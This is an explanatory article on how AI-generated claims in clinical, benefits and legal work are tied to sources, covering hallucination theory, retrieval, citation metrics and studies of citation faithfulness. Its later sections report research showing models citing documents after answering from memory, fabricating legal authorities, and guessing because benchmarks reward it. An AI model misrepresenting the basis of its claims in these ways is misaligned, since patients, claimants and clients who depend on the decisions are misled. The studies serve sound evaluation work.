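# Linking AI-generated claims to evidence in medical, eligibility and legal decisions

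## AI-generated claims, their sources and the decisions that rest on them

Before making decisions, clinicians, benefits caseworkers, insurers and lawyers now read text written by language models, such as an answer to a question about a drug, a summary of a claimant's file or a paragraph of legal argument. A language model is a program that picks up statistical patterns from a very large body of text and then generates new text a fragment at a time. Much of this text consists of claims, which are single statements that can be true or false and that someone might act on. Some systems add an evidence link to a claim. This is a pointer to the source that supposedly supports the claim, ideally to the exact passage. Examples include a numbered citation in a chatbot's answer and a button that opens the right page of a patient's chart.

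People disagree about whether to require links between AI-generated claims and evidence before acting on the claims, and about how good those links must be. The answers depend partly on how the text was produced and partly on what the decision involves.

### Three decisions

Three invented cases show who acts on such claims and who pays when they are false.

A clinician asks an AI system whether a patient who is twelve weeks pregnant should take low-dose aspirin to lower her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure. The system replies that guidelines recommend it for patients like her. If that is false, she takes a drug for months with no benefit and some risk of side effects. A false "no" could be worse, since she would go without protection she needed. Either way, the harm falls on her and the baby, and the clinician risks a complaint or lawsuit.

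A benefits caseworker reads an AI summary of a claimant's file that gives 3 March as the date she stopped work. The employer's letter in the file gives 31 March. Depending on the scheme, that date can determine when payments start or which month's earnings count. An error can leave the claimant without money she was due, or cause the agency to overpay her and later ask for the money back.

A lawyer's AI-written draft cites a court decision to support the claim that a tenant may withhold rent while the heating is broken. The decision may not exist, or the court may have held something else. The client may lose the argument and suffer the consequences, the opposing lawyer wastes hours looking for the case, and a judge who misses the error may write a false rule into a judgment that others then cite.

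The patient probably never sees the AI system's answer, and the claimant may never see the summary, so an error often harms someone other than the person who could catch it.

### How a model writes a sentence with no source behind it

To produce an answer, a language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The program selects one, and the cycle repeats. The probabilities come from the model's parameters, billions of numbers that training has adjusted to fit the training text. The cycle has no step for looking up a document, so the same procedure produces sentences about real and imaginary guidelines, in equally confident prose.

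Researchers call a plausible falsehood of this kind a hallucination. Fabricated output is a hallucination that refers to something that does not exist, such as an article nobody wrote, a quotation that does not appear in the document, or a decision no court issued.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain the errors statistically. They compare writing a valid statement with an easier task, which is to look at a statement and judge whether it is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Any model yields a yes-or-no classifier: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. On a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors, Kalai and colleagues prove that

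err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the chance that the model generates an error, err_IIV is the classifier's error rate on the "is it valid" task, and δ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after the first stage of training. Birthdays show what this means. Each person has 364 wrong dates to one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern in other people's birthdays helps with one that the training data lack. The classifier does badly, so the model errs, even if every training document was accurate. The same reasoning gives a rough floor: if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

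The date on which a claimant left a job probably appears nowhere in a model's training data, and the holding of a rarely cited court decision probably appears in only a few documents there. Standard advice on a common drug appears in thousands of documents, so a model may well reproduce it correctly. A claim without a source can therefore be true, but readers can't reliably tell from its wording whether it is.

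Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but developers rarely reward that answer. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a blank, so any guess that might be correct has a higher expected score than a blank. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) identifies another source of error in the human ratings that developers use in later training, because raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them. It also reports a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Xu's definition would presumably count "I don't know" as a mismatch too, which would make the proof consistent with Kalai's result.

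### What retrieval changes

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method in which a system first fetches documents and then writes its answer with them in view. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and computed a vector for each, a list of numbers that captures roughly what the passage is about. A retriever computed a vector for the question as well and picked out the few passages that matched it best. A generator then wrote the answer from the question and the passages together. With x for the question, z for a passage and y for the answer, one version of the system assigned an answer the probability

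p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

where the sum runs over the top-ranked passages, so a passage counts for more the better it matches the question.

Lewis and colleagues called the parameters the system's parametric memory and the index of documents its non-parametric memory. The main benefit for the three cases is that people can read, correct and replace the documents, which they cannot easily do with parameters. A system given the claimant's file can report a leaving date that was not in its training text, and the caseworker can open the letter the date came from.

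A system with retrieval can still answer from its parameters. The 2020 system sometimes gave a correct answer that none of its retrieved passages contained. That helps in a quiz, but a caseworker given such an answer would see a real document next to a claim that the document does not contain. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis of errors also covers systems with search and retrieval.

Many current products leave more of the process to the model. AWS's *Web Search* describes a tool on Amazon's cloud platform that lets the model search when a request seems to need current information. The model receives each result's title, web address and a snippet of its text. OpenAI's *Web search* describes a similar tool that can also open pages and search within them. In its standard setup the model may answer without searching, so a product that advertises web search can still answer from the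 model's parameters alone.

### Where the citation comes from

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers on text generation with evidence, notes that standard RAG fetches documents but does not cite them by itself, so a designer has to add a citation mechanism.

Citation mechanisms differ in when the source enters the process. A model can write a citation from its parameters alone, without consulting a document. It can reproduce the pattern of a case name, volume number and year, so the lawyer's non-existent decision could easily arise this way. A system can also retrieve documents before or during writing and cite them. Another design writes the answer first and then searches for sources that match each claim, so the sources play no part in producing the claims. Finally, the user can supply the documents, as the caseworker does with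 a benefit file.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, built a clinical system of the second kind that draws on four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. A language model reads summaries of the guidelines' sections and selects the relevant ones. A second model receives the question and those sections, and is instructed to put a marker after every clinical claim. The marker holds the section's identifier and a short quotation, which the model must copy word for word. An interface could then turn the markers into numbered links that open the quotations. But the model generates the quotations the same way it generates the rest of its answer, so they may not match the source exactly.

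Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of the company's Claude models, describes a way around that weakness. Software splits the supplied documents into sentences, the model outputs references to them in a fixed format, and the software takes the quoted text from the document itself. Anthropic has described the resulting citations as guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the documents. This rules out invented quotations, but not quotations that fail to support the claim. Some claims may also have no citation, and Anthropic tells developers who extract fields from a document to check that each field has one. The feature also cannot cite scanned pages without extractable text, which could be a serious gap in benefit files full of scanned letters.

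A working link can lead to a real document that doesn't support the claim. *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes an AI-generated answer that recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The cited source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy.

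OpenAI's tool shows only the most relevant references as inline citations. A separate field lists every web address the model consulted, and that list is often longer. A lawyer who checks only the inline citations may therefore miss some of the sources the model consulted for its answer.

### Rule, fact and application

The decisions in all three cases have the same three parts: a general rule, a fact about this person or matter, and a step that applies the rule to the fact. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British benefits ministry, teaches its staff a version of this in *ADM A1*, a chapter of guidance on evidence and decision making. Staff consider the evidence, establish the facts from it, and apply the law to those facts. Social Security Scotland's *Principles of Decision Making for Adult Disability Payment* separates a "finding of fact" from a "conclusion of law", and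 adds that the two can influence each other. That seems right, because a caseworker cannot tell which facts matter until she knows what the rule requires.

Each part needs a different kind of evidence. A rule needs an authority, meaning a source that states a general rule or finding, such as a guideline, regulation or court decision. A fact about the person needs support from the case record, such as the chart, benefit file or court file. The application needs visible reasoning, meaning written steps from the rule's conditions to the facts that a reader can follow and dispute.

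| Case | Rule: authority | Fact: case record | Application: visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin in pregnancy | Guideline on who should take it | Chart entries on earlier pregnancies, allergies and other drugs | Why this patient belongs to the group, and why nothing excludes her |
| Date of stopping work | Regulation on when entitlement begins | Employer's letter, wage slips | How the date changes the award |
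| Cited court decision | The decision itself | Lease, repair requests, dates without heating | Why the client's situation is close enough to the one the court decided |

A link to the wrong kind of source does not support a claim, however authoritative the source is. For example, a clinical guideline cannot show that a particular patient had high blood pressure in an earlier pregnancy, and a wage slip cannot show what a regulation requires.

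Laws and guidelines also go out of date. DWP tells its staff to apply the law in force when the claimant applied, and to apply any later change only from the day it takes effect, unless the legislation provides otherwise. A link to the wrong year's version of a regulation can therefore support a rule that doesn't apply to the case. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, similarly argues that professional bodies update clinical guidelines very infrequently.

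Documents in a case record differ in strength. In DWP's examples, an employer's statement about the claimant's work is direct evidence, a neighbour's account of seeing her leave and return each day in work clothes is indirect evidence, and a record of what others said about her work is hearsay. Direct evidence generally carries more weight, as does evidence from close to the event. DWP also allows secondary evidence, such as a doctor's report on a video that no longer exists, if it is given appropriate weight. The guidance does not discuss AI, but a machine summary of an employer's letter looks like secondary evidence. Since the letter is still in the file, the caseworker has little reason to rely on the summary alone.

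She has another reason to look, because the claimant may find the error hard to challenge. Under DWP's rules, a claimant can appeal against an outcome, such as a refusal of benefit, but generally not against a finding of fact on its own. To challenge the date, the claimant has to know that the refusal was based on it and appeal against the refusal.

The application step is the hardest to cite because usually no document contains it. In *Evidence based medicine*, an editorial that helped to define the term, Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996) insisted that even excellent research may not suit an individual patient, and that clinicians need their expertise to decide whether it applies. *Position* describes a case in which OpenEvidence, an AI system for clinicians, followed the guidelines but gave the wrong answer for a patient in a prescribing cascade, where one drug's side effect looks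 like a new illness and prompts a second prescription. It recommended raising the dose of furosemide, a drug that makes the body shed fluid, when the dose should have been lowered. A clinician could have checked every guideline behind that answer and found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in applying them to that patient.

### Text and scores

Hospitals, insurers and agencies also use programs that output a number instead of a claim in words, such as a 0.82 probability that a patient will return to hospital within a month, or a score that marks a benefit claim for investigation. A formula computes the number from inputs such as age, past admissions or recent payments. The score has no source passage, because no document states that this patient's risk is 0.82. A reviewer can instead check whether the inputs match the case record, how the formula weighs them, and how often the predicted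 outcome occurred among people with similar scores.

Stanford HAI placed generative AI in a grey area between two older technologies, medical information websites and medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration did not regulate websites that only reported established medical information, but it did evaluate, before use, devices that interpret a patient's data and make predictions. A single paragraph of generated text can report established information and also interpret a patient's data. If it includes a score of 0.82, a link to the program's output can show that the program produced that score, but not whether the score is a good prediction.

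For claims in words, it matters what a passage must contain to support a claim and whether the system actually drew on the passage it cites. Measurement can show how often current citations support their claims, how long people need to check them, and how much of the checking software can do. Regulators, courts and professional bodies in medicine, public benefits and law already have their own expectations, but someone still has to decide in which decisions a missing link between claim and evidence should stop a person from acting.

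## When a source supports a claim

Because a link between a claim and a source can fail in several ways, someone who wants to rely on the claim can work through six tests, roughly in order of how long they take:

1. The source exists and the link leads to it.
2. Any quotation matches the wording of the source.
3. The passage establishes every part of the claim.
4. The claim is no stronger than the passage and covers no wider group of people or cases.
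5. The source is current and has standing, which means that it is the kind of source that can settle the point.
6. The answer leaves out no stronger source that points the other way.

A linked passage fully supports a claim if it is real and establishes every part of the claim, at the strength stated and for the people the claim covers. It partially supports the claim if it establishes only some of the parts. Whether the source is still current and whether a better source contradicts it are separate questions, which readers usually cannot answer from the passage alone.

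### Existence and wording

A database lookup can usually show whether a source exists. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, separates fabricated authorities from misrepresented ones, which exist but do not support the statement. One court filing cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* with the right volume, court and year, but quoted a passage about a lawyer's duty to supervise that does not appear in the opinion. The idea fits the general principles of the *Zubulake* decisions, so a lawyer who knows the field could easily miss the error.

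Software can test a quotation by searching the source for it, but someone has to decide how close the match must be. In their test of clinical question answering, Zhang and colleagues accepted exact matches and those that differed only in capitals, dashes, spacing and similar formatting. They also accepted a quotation with an ellipsis if its pieces appeared in the source in the right order, but such a quotation can reverse the source's meaning. If a guideline contains the sentence "Clinicians should not offer daily aspirin to healthy adults over 70," a model could quote it as "Clinicians should … offer daily aspirin to healthy adults over 70" and pass, since both pieces are there in order.

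*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes a stricter method called FullCite. Each citation contains a document identifier and a snippet. As the model writes the snippet, software allows only text that matches the document. Like Anthropic's citation feature, this prevents invented quotations, but the model can still quote an irrelevant passage.

### The "according to" test

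A widely used definition of support comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They define what makes a statement "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. Let s be a statement that a reader can understand on its own, given the time t at which someone makes it. Let P be one or more parts of a body of documents, such as paragraphs of a web page or entries in a database. The system must supply P along with s. The statement is attributable to P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence

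"According to P, s."

Many generated sentences can't be understood on their own, so the definition applies to what a sentence means in context. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, "He was 25 years old" means "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released", and the hearer judges that version. A sentence fails without being checked against a source if a reader cannot tell what it means.

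Rashkin and colleagues asked raters whether they understood the output before showing them the source. They found this order crucial for keeping raters strict, because people who can see the source tend to fill in what the output leaves vague. A caseworker checking a summary of a benefit file could likewise decide what the summary claims before opening the original letter.

The raters also had to apply the test strictly. They marked an output as not fully attributable if it changed a slight detail, left out important context or used misleading wording, and one unsupported stretch of text was enough to fail the whole output. A summary that gives 3 March instead of 31 March would therefore fail, even if the rest were accurate.

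AIS covers what the passage establishes, including how strongly and for whom. By design, it excludes the quality of the source and whether the statement is true, so "According to this forum post, aspirin cures pre-eclampsia" could pass.

### Scoring a whole answer

An answer usually contains several statements and several links, so researchers use two proportions to sum it up. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined both for human raters:

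citation recall = statements that their linked sources fully support / statements that need support

citation precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

Here N is the number of citations in the answer, and T_fs is the number that fully support their statement. T_ps is the number that partially support their statement, counted only when the statement's citations fully support it together and none does so alone. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence crediting cycling with better heart health and lower cholesterol. If one cited page supports only the heart claim and another supports only the cholesterol claim, both citations count toward T_ps.

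Low recall means many statements lack adequate support, and low precision means many links waste the reader's time. An answer that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. The harmonic mean of the two, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only when both are high.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned this into a calculation that software can run. They used a natural language inference model, a program trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Write φ(passage, statement) = 1 if the program judges that the passage establishes the statement, and 0 otherwise. A statement has recall 1 if it has at least one citation and φ = 1 for all its cited passages joined together. A citation c is irrelevant if both of these hold:

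φ(c, statement) = 0

φ(the other cited passages, statement) = 1

A citation has precision 1 if its statement has recall 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The answer's precision is the average precision of its citations.

An invented summary of a benefit file shows how the two versions work and where they part:

| Statement | Linked documents | What they support |
|---|---|---|
| She worked at the bakery until 31 March and received monthly pay. | Employer's letter, employer's email, March wage slip | Letter and email each give the date; the slip shows monthly pay |
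| She earned £1,240 in March. | March wage slip, tenancy agreement | The slip supports it fully; the agreement has no bearing on it |
| She left because the bakery closed. | Employer's letter | The letter confirms that she left but gives no reason |
| She lives with her brother. | None | Nothing |

Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50% on both versions. Under Liu's rule, four of the six citations count towards precision. The wage slip fully supports the statement about earnings, and the letter, email and slip each count as partial support for the opening statement. The tenancy agreement does not count. The letter cited for her reason for leaving does not count either, because that statement is not fully supported. Precision is (1 + 3)/6, or 67%, and F1 is 57%.

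Gao's rule gives 33%. The letter cannot establish the opening statement alone, and the email and wage slip together can establish it without the letter, so the letter is irrelevant. The email is irrelevant for the same reason, and only the two citations of the wage slip count as relevant. Gao and colleagues wanted to tolerate redundant sources, since readers may welcome several citations for medical advice, but they acknowledge that their method does not account for partial support. Here it lowers the summary's score for citing two documents that agree with each other, which a caseworker would probably count in the summary's favour.

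Scorers can also give half a mark for partial support, which would raise this summary's recall to 62.5% because the letter does establish that she left. A reported figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts the same recall and precision measures to sources that include more than text.

Each method also needs a rule for which words a citation covers. Liu and colleagues scored whole sentences and noted that a citation after two statements might support both or only the later one. Zhang and colleagues credited a citation only to the nearest preceding sentence that made a claim. Under that rule, a model that puts all its citations at the end of an answer leaves most of its sentences unsupported. This seems fair to the reader, who would have to work out which citation supports which sentence.

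An average does not show which statement is unsupported. If the scheme penalises people who leave work without good reason, the unsupported explanation that the bakery closed may decide the case, but the average gives it no more weight than the statement about where she lives.

Neither measure can detect what an answer omits. Gao and colleagues tried copying the first two sentences of the best-matching passage and citing that passage. The resulting answers had almost perfect citation scores but covered little of what the question asked. A legal draft could likewise cite an appeal decision accurately but omit a higher court's later decision overruling it. Every link in the draft would pass, and the lawyer would find the problem only by searching outside the draft.

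### The aspirin claim, part by part

Zhang and colleagues give a real example close to the case of the pregnant patient. A model wrote that the clinician should counsel a woman about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to lower her risk of pre-eclampsia. Next to the claim it put a verbatim quotation from an American guideline. Splitting the claim into parts and giving each a 1 or a 0 shows what the quotation establishes:

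| Part of the claim | Matching words in the quotation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician should counsel her about low-dose aspirin | "should be counseled about the benefits of low-dose" aspirin | 1 |
| The dose is 81 mg a day | "81 mg/day" | 1 |
| She should start from 12 weeks' gestation | None | 0 |
| The aim is to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia | "to reduce the risk of preeclampsia" | 1 |

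The source supports three of the claim's four parts, so the verdict is partial support. A strict scorer gives the claim 0, one who awards half marks gives it 0.5, and averaging over the parts gives 0.75. When a patient is exactly twelve weeks pregnant, whether she starts now or later depends on the unsupported part, so the strict score best describes the clinician's position.

The quotation also begins in the middle of a sentence and leaves out whom clinicians should counsel. Zhang and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a source supports a claim. They told it to read the original question for context and not to penalise a claim for conditions already stated in the question. That is reasonable for scoring the sentence, but a clinician who sees only the quotation cannot check whether this woman belongs to the group the guideline covers. If eligibility were counted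 as a fifth part of the claim, the quotation would establish three of the five parts.

The timing may still be correct, even though the quotation omits it. Zhang and colleagues used a model to search for the missing support in the guideline sections each system had read. For every system, the model found suitable passages for at least 87% of the partially supported claims with additions like this one. Apparently, a system can read the evidence and use it in its answer, but then attach a quotation too short to include it.

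### Four ways a claim outruns its source

The timing in the aspirin claim is what Zhang and colleagues call an unsupported addition, a point that the quotation doesn't cover. Their other three types are overstatements of a point that is in the quotation. An invented guideline passage shows the difference: "Clinicians may consider aspirin for women with two moderate risk factors. Studies found an association between aspirin and fewer preterm births."

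"Women with two moderate risk factors may take aspirin, ideally at bedtime" contains an unsupported addition, the advice to take it at bedtime. "Clinicians should give aspirin to women with two moderate risk factors" is strength inflation because it presents an option as a recommendation. "Clinicians may consider aspirin for all pregnant women" is scope inflation because it widens the group. "Aspirin prevents preterm births" is a causal upgrade because it presents an association as a cause.

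The judge had to choose a single label. It first checked whether the quotation made the claim's point at all. If not, the label was "unsupported addition", even if the claim was worded forcefully. If the quotation made the point but the claim overstated it, the judge checked for causal upgrade, scope inflation and strength inflation, in that order, and chose the first that fitted. When a claim contained both an overstatement and an addition, the judge labelled the overstatement. It labelled the whole claim "contradicted" if the quotation asserted the opposite of even one point. When two verdicts fitted equally well, it chose the one that gave less credit.

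Unsupported additions made up the vast majority of the shortfalls. The rules may partly explain this, because a claim counts as scope inflation only if the quotation states the narrower group. A quotation that starts after the words "women with two moderate risk factors" leaves that group out, so it can't show that the claim inflated the scope. With shorter quotations, an inflated scope will more often look like an addition or be missed.

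Inflation has probably been studied most carefully in summaries of research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked whether summaries dropped a number or quantifier (so that a finding about 75% of participants became a statement about patients in general), moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into advice. They compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. The odds that a model's summary of a medical article contained such a generalisation were nearly five times those for summaries by expert human writers. Models generalised more when asked to avoid inaccuracies than when simply asked to summarise.

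The newest of those models date from early 2025, and the Claude models among them did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, so the rates may not describe current systems. The categories still help readers know what to check. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements are sometimes justified and are necessary to science. They used the original text as the baseline and did not judge whether its generalisations were justified. For a clinician, this suggests that a trial report can support "the drug lowered blood pressure in this trial", while "doctors should prescribe the drug" needs a guideline or an argument.

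### Hard cases

Some claims need two sources. For example, it takes both a regulation and the employer's letter to establish the date a claimant's entitlement begins. AIS allows for this because P can have several parts, and it also allows reasoning that connects them. Checking the claim is much easier if each link follows the words it supports, because otherwise the reader has to search both documents for every part of it.

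A calculation can also depend on assumptions that its source doesn't state. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a claim that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the reader has to know that the trilogy consists of those three films and assume that every figure refers to the version shown in cinemas. An AI-written benefit calculation could hide a similar assumption, such as treating a four-week figure as monthly. Supporting the result therefore requires showing the working as well as linking to the inputs.

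Support is harder to judge when it depends on an inference that any professional would make but a layperson would not. Another of Zhang's examples is the claim that certain statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, can reduce LDL cholesterol by at least 50%. The quotation mentioned only "high-intensity" reductions. American cholesterol guidelines define high-intensity statin treatment by that 50% threshold, so a cardiologist might consider the figure supported, but the published scoring treats the claim as partially supported. The claim also listed doses that were not in the quotation and could not be inferred from its terminology.

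AIS does not resolve this, since its generic hearer has no medical or legal training. Rashkin and colleagues let raters flag sources that needed expert knowledge, which removed those items from the scores. That makes sense for news articles and encyclopedia entries, but in medicine and law it would remove much of the material. A better rule for professional use is to rely on the reader's training for the meaning of standard terms, and to require a link or a written step for anything another professional might dispute. People will still disagree about which points need one, as human and automated judges generally do about partial support.

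When a claim reports that something is absent, such as "the file contains no medical evidence", there is no passage to quote. Zhang and colleagues did not count a system's report that it had found nothing as a claim, which is sensible for scoring guideline answers. In a benefit file, however, such a report can be false and may be the reason for a refusal. It should therefore link to a record of the search that lists which documents the system read, when it read them and which pages it could not read. That record can support "no medical report appears in the fourteen documents searched", but it cannot show that no report exists or that the claimant is well.

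A claim that cites a retracted paper or a repealed regulation can pass the "according to" test indefinitely. The AIS definition includes a time t, but only to fix what the statement means. For example, no one can judge "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" without a date. The definition doesn't require the source to still hold at time t. Zhang and colleagues note that a clinical claim that is fully supported under their own measure may be wrong because the guideline is outdated. The link should therefore identify the version of the source, and someone has to check whether a later one has replaced it.

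A true claim can also have a poor link. Verma's hardest examples cite the right court decision but the wrong page, such as a statement about the duty to give notice that cites a page about remedies. The topic and vocabulary still match, so the citation can look sound until someone reads the page. *AtomCite* (2026) describes software that compares each claim with its cited page and up to two pages on either side. If it finds support nearby, it keeps the claim and corrects the page number. If it finds none, it removes the claim, and if the evidence conflicts, it keeps the claim and flags it. Correcting the page number makes sense, but removing the claim could delete a true one whose support is ten pages away. In a legal or benefit file, it would be safer to keep the claim and mark it "no support found near this page".

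Not every citation is meant to support a claim. Verma, working with three legal analysts, sorted legal citations into substantive ones, which support a legal rule; procedural ones, which trace a case through the courts; and secondary ones, which give background, comparison or contrary authority. About 70% of the citations in the court opinions and briefs were substantive. Signals such as "see", "cf." and "but see" often introduce secondary citations. A checker that applied the "according to" test to a "but see" citation would report a failure even though the lawyer had properly disclosed contrary authority.

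### How much text a link should point to

The amount of text a link points to determines which checks a reader can do quickly. Schreieder and colleagues classify published systems by whether their evidence is a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a shorter string of text. If the link is to a whole guideline, a clinician can see who published it and when, but might have to search a hundred pages for one dose. A link to a section narrows the search and keeps the conditions and exceptions in view. A link to a sentence lets the reader compare its wording with the claim immediately. If a verbatim quotation appears beside the claim, the reader doesn't need to open the document to compare them, and software can confirm that the quoted words are in the source, but the reader can't see what the model left out.

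Gao and colleagues chose 100-word passages, partly because people can check them more easily than the entire web pages that Bing Chat cited in 2023. Many later designers asked models to cite single sentences. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can do this. They cut documents into chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, gave four openly available models the whole document each time, and asked for answers that cited the chunks. Larger chunks contain more text, so the researchers compared only statements that cited roughly the same total number of sentences.

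Citation F1 was lowest with chunks of one or two sentences. It peaked at four to eight sentences, about a paragraph, in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text. Moving from the smallest chunks to the best size raised F1 by 2% to 97% (median 40%) but barely changed the correctness of the answers. One example shows why larger chunks helped. A sentence names a man, Alberic III, and the sentences after it describe his family relationship without repeating his name. The model cited the sentence with the name, which does not establish the relationship, whereas a paragraph would have contained both.

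Larger chunks have an advantage in this scoring because a chunk counts towards precision if any part of it is relevant. Wang and colleagues reply that recall, which depends on all the cited text joined together, does not share this advantage and usually fell at the largest chunk size. This is good evidence that larger chunks are not always better, but some of the measured gain over single sentences probably still comes from the lenient precision rule.

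The researchers did not measure how long people take to check each format, and they leave that question open. Their results weaken the common assumption that a citation can be one well-chosen sentence that a reader can verify at a glance. For statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences in total, models restricted to citing single sentences cited about nine per statement, and only 30–39% of those were relevant. When the researchers rated a sample themselves, they had the impression that they often needed to read the text around very short chunks, and that finding the relevant words became the main task in chunks of 16 sentences or more.

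The best size also depended on the claim. In the detailed comparison, 16 sentences worked best for summaries of government reports, and four for questions that combined separate facts. One line of a letter may be enough to support a leaving date, but supporting a claim about a court's holding may require the paragraph that limits it.

Designers can also ask for better quotations. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a passage that supports every point of the claim instead of a short passage, full support rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points and quotations became about 1.27 times as long. A system can also show the quotation next to the claim and open the source at the surrounding paragraph. For the aspirin claim, the clinician could immediately compare the dose in the claim with the dose in the quotation, then read the paragraph to see which women the recommendation covers.

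## Whether the cited source is the real basis of the claim

A cited passage can fully support a claim that the system got from somewhere else. Suppose someone asks a system for the capital of Germany and gives it a document that says "The capital of Germany is Berlin." The system answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The reader sees the same text whether the system took the answer from the document or produced it from its parameters and then cited the document because it matched.

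Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use a version of this example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement. For the citation to be faithful, the system must also have retrieved the document, and the document must have had a causal effect on the statement. They use the term "post-rationalization" for cases where a model answers from memory and then attaches a matching document. Systems that write an answer first and search for sources later always cite after the fact. It is less clear how often this happens when the model has the documents in its input as it writes.

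Researchers don't use these words consistently. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, use "corroborative" for sources that support an output and "contributive" for sources that influenced it. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, which introduced the FullCite method, measures "claim-citation faithfulness" by checking whether the citation supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues call this correctness. A hospital or agency that sees a high faithfulness score for a product should ask which property the developer measured.

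### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained for retrieval-augmented generation. The model used five Wikipedia passages to answer real user questions and cited them. The researchers then took a short phrase from a cited statement, added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. A bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" is not evidence for the statement, so if the model cited the altered passage, they took this as a sign that it had matched a source to the statement after the fact.

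When an answer repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage came from a random document, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The 57% is how often a test designed to produce an unfaithful citation succeeded, though people often quote it as the share of citations that are unfaithful. It is therefore weak evidence of how often a model cites after the fact in ordinary use.

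Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

For passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the attributable rate was 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 2.9% on questions about other web pages. The control made the biggest difference for passages that the model already cited for another sentence. When any citation of these passages counted, planting appeared to work 79–90% of the time, but the model cited them every time without planting because the researchers had selected them for being cited.

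In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

Khan and Bhuyan admit that this has another explanation. They had told the model to answer only from the passages, and after the planting, the cartoon summary did contain the words. The test also shows how a model picks a citation, not where it got the answer. The model may well have read Ledger's name in the right article and then attached the wrong citation number.

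They also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model. The training reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct and never on the citations, so it makes sense that none cited detectably better than the original. One did slightly worse on the web questions. The test gave every agent the same passages, so it doesn't measure how they cite when they search for themselves.

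### Changing a fact in the documents

A researcher can test where an answer came from by changing the fact in the documents and seeing whether the answer changes too. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with six open models. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. A model that reported the false number had used the passages, and one that repeated the original number had used its memory. They discarded answers that gave neither number. They also discarded answers that gave both, except when the model reported the false number and objected to it.

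The share of answers that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% (70 of 446) for Llama-3.1-8B. It tended to rise with size among the five Qwen models. In the four models with at least three billion parameters, 89–100% of the answers from memory still included a citation.

The rate depends heavily on how the researchers edit the passages. In their first version, they mistakenly left the true year in the passages' titles, so a model could copy it from there and appear to have answered from memory. With dates moved by 18 to 40 years, fixing this cut one model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same model's rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. It is reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date, so the small edits probably give the better estimate.

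Some models also detected the edits. When an edited passage dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, the largest Qwen model repeated the date but added that the source might contain an error. Another model relied on an edited passage and wrote that Apple released the first iPhone on June 29, 1967, so its citation was faithful even though the claim was false.

When one Qwen model could give the right value without seeing any passages, 13.2% of its answers came from memory, compared with 2.9% when it could not. This suggests that answering from memory and adding a citation afterwards is a bigger risk for well-known rules, such as standard drug doses, than for facts in a case record.

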